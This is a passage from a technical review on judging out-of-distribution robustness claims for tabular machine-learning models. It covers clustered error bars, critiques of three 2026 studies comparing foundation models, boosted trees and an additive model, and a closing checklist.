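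Tabular foundation models complicate these rules because they usually have no tuning step. Researchers commonly add the validation rows to the labelled rows the model reads by default. When Rubachev and colleagues did this with TabPFN-3.5 on three tables, its OOD performance improved but still declined as they added more old training data. A plain network that used the recent validation rows only for tuning was generally more stable. For a fair comparison, researchers therefore have to report which model learned from the recent rows and which only used them to choose settings.

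### Counting domains as well as rows

Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them, and a tester wants to estimate that average from 10,000 patients. If the patients were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.8 points. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, it is really this wide:

| Hospitals | Patients per hospital | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
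|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.3 | ±6.3 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.2 | ±2.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.8 | ±1.6 |

A tester with many domains can estimate this uncertainty from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)).

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of rows, s_ic is the score on row i of domain c, and s̄ is the average score. Each product compares two rows from the same domain. If a model does unusually well on most patients at one hospital and unusually badly on most at another, the products are mostly positive and the resulting standard error is larger.

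With only a few domains, this estimate is unreliable. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the problem on tests of language models. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which has the same purpose as the clustered formula, raised this to 85%. For 40 programming tasks from two repositories, resampling the repositories gave 53%, and for tasks from a single repository it gave 0%, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

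Qiu instead estimated the variation between sources from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and used it to widen the intervals. This brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores. Someone testing a model on data from two new hospitals could similarly estimate the variation from a larger earlier study, if the hospitals in that study differ from one another about as much as the new ones do.

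A comparison of two models should use the difference between their scores in each domain, since both tend to score lower at a hospital where prediction is hard. If one model leads by 1, 3, −1, 2 and 2 points at five hospitals, its average lead is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.3. The interval includes zero, so leading at four of the five hospitals doesn't establish that the model is better on average. Retraining with new random seeds doesn't increase the number of hospitals. Zaveri trained each chosen setting with five seeds for 14 target domains and notes that the results don't count as 70 independent domains.

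### Foundation models on HELOC, Childhood Lead and Voting

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: predicting repayment of home-equity loans (HELOC), lead in children's blood (Childhood Lead) and voter turnout (Voting). The models were four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. All ran with default settings and five random seeds, but TabFM and LimiX have no results for Voting because of their computing demands. The researchers did not run boosted trees.

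The paper reports drops in AUC from 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest on Childhood Lead and the smallest on Voting. It says that no model did as well out of distribution as in distribution, but it also reports some negative gaps, where a model did better out of distribution.

The ranking of tasks by performance gap depends on the metric. Gardner and colleagues found that boosted trees had a much larger accuracy gap on HELOC (22.6 points) than on Childhood Lead (5.1 points). The HELOC split greatly changes the share of people who repay, which can lower accuracy at a fixed decision threshold but doesn't directly affect AUC. The models also differ, so the metric may not explain the whole reversal in ranking.

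The HELOC gaps are also imprecise, because the in-distribution test set has only 278 people. If repayers and defaulters were equally common among them, an AUC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.03, half the largest gap in the study. Running five seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses TableShift's fixed test set.

Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining on real data doesn't make a model more robust. Their comparison can't support this, because it counts TabPFN and TabFM as pretrained on real data. Loza and colleagues themselves describe TabFM as trained on synthetic tables, and so was TabPFN, according to the adaptation study described next.

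### Adapting foundation models to subpopulation shift

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, compared foundation models directly with trees in October 2026. They also proposed a way to adapt a foundation model when some groups are rare in the training data:

1. Cluster the training rows within each outcome, using the model's internal features. The clusters serve as estimated groups, so nobody has to supply real group labels.
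2. Retrain only the small part of the model that controls how much weight each labelled row gets in a prediction. In TabPFN-3, this is 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total.
3. Train it with group DRO on the estimated groups.

For each of several yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, the researchers divided the data into four groups by attribute and outcome. Mean accuracy is the average of the four groups' accuracies, weighted equally, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. They averaged both measures over the attributes. The first two columns cover five public datasets on income, bank marketing, credit-card default, online shopping and taxi rides. The last two cover income predictions transferred between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

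| Model | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst group | State transfers, mean | State transfers, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 78.2% | 64.3% |
| CatBoost | 72.8% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 64.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.4% | 49.3% | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| GEORGE, a network trained on estimated groups | 72.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% | 62.9% |
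| TabPFN-3, adapted | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 68.3% |

Without adaptation, the two TabPFN models lead the tree-based models by 1 to 3 points on the five datasets and by almost nothing on the transfers between states. Adaptation raises TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy by 25 points on the five datasets but by only 4 on the transfers.

The scoring probably exaggerates the larger gain. Each group contains only one outcome, so a model that rarely predicts an uncommon outcome will do badly on the groups with that outcome. About 85% of the shopping sessions end without a purchase, for example, and predicting "purchase" more readily would improve accuracy on the rest. Kim and colleagues tuned the trees for log loss but selected the adapted models by worst-group accuracy on the estimated groups. Choosing a decision threshold for XGBoost by the same criterion would make the comparison fairer. However,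 fine-tuning TabPFN with extra weight on the rarer outcome reached only 48.4%, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Some of the groups are also very small. The shopping test has 1,233 sessions, about 185 of which end in a purchase. Any attribute divides these 185 into two groups, and the smaller has at most about 92 sessions. An accuracy near 55% on that group therefore has a standard error of at least 5 points.

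The adaptation can also lower worst-group accuracy, as it did on the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, from 71.9% to 66.4%. The researchers suggest that the estimated groups may not have matched the groups used for scoring. A second version of the method, which trains on mixtures of predictions from different subsets of the data, did better on the transfers, with an average worst-group accuracy of 71.9%.

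### An additive model against LightGBM

A GA²M predicts by adding a smooth curve for each feature and a smooth surface for each pair of features, so people can plot and inspect every part of it. In the November 2026 study that held out hard-to-predict regions of ordinary datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared their own version, CoGA²M, with LightGBM. In the final comparison, which covers 22 of the 40 datasets, LightGBM's R² fell by an average of 0.247 more than CoGA²M's, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488.

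CoGA²M had the smaller drop on 18 datasets but the higher OOD score on only 16. The other two are real cases of the problem with models 1 and 2:

| Dataset | CoGA²M, ID → OOD | LightGBM, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 0.810 → 0.568 | 0.839 → 0.573 |
| Pole | 0.958 → 0.852 | 0.989 → 0.864 |

The average also depends heavily on two of the 22 datasets (laptop prices and treasury data), which account for 62% of the total difference. Without them, the average falls to 0.10.

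The exclusions matter even more. The researchers dropped 18 datasets, mostly because both models failed on them, with an OOD R² below zero. But on two of these datasets, both about computer activity, CoGA²M scored −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored −5.7 and −5.5. Adding these two back would change the average difference from 0.25 in CoGA²M's favour to about 13.6 against it. The smooth model thus seems to fill most holes better than LightGBM but occasionally makes absurd predictions.

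R² is an awkward metric for this test because part of any drop can come from the choice of held-out region rather than from worse predictions. R² equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target in the test set. With a mean squared error of 1, R² is 0.9 if the variance is 10, but 0.5 in a held-out region where the variance is 2. Reporting the error in the target's own units would show whether the predictions got worse.

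### What the three comparisons say about foundation models and trees

Only Kim and colleagues tested foundation models and trees on the same shifts, so we can't use the other two studies to check which is better. In Kim's comparison, unadapted foundation models had a small advantage over trees on familiar populations and practically none across states. This fits BeyondArena's finding that foundation models do best on small tables with random splits and worse on grouped data. The studies by Loza and Kim both found that pretraining on many tables doesn't by itself make a model robust. The GA²M study's shift test includes no foundation model, so it provides no evidence on this question.

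The three datasets used by Loza and colleagues are enough to refute a universal claim, such as that foundation models never lose performance under shift. They can't support the paper's suggestion about which kind of shift is most harmful, because each kind appears in only one dataset. Childhood Lead differs from Voting in size, features and target as well as in the kind of shift.

Three datasets would also be too few to establish that one type of model is generally better. If two models were equally good, one of them would win on all three datasets a quarter of the time. Even if one model won on every dataset, there would have to be at least six independent datasets for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test of wins and losses. Testing nine models doesn't help, because they are all tested on the same three shifts.

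### A checklist for a published robustness claim

1. Find the ID and OOD scores of every model. Don't accept a smaller gap as evidence of a better model.
2. Check that the metric matches the decision the model will support, especially if the outcome is rare or its frequency changes.
3. Find out which data chose each model's settings, and whether any model received labelled target rows that its competitors did not.
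4. Look for well-tuned boosted trees and a plain neural network among the competitors.
5. Count the held-out domains, and ignore intervals that reflect only rows or random seeds.
6. Read the list of excluded datasets and check whether restoring them would change the conclusion.
7. If the shift is simulated, look for evidence that changes of that strength occur. A breaking point means little without it.
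8. Look for the cases where the method did worse, and ask whether your own application resembles them.
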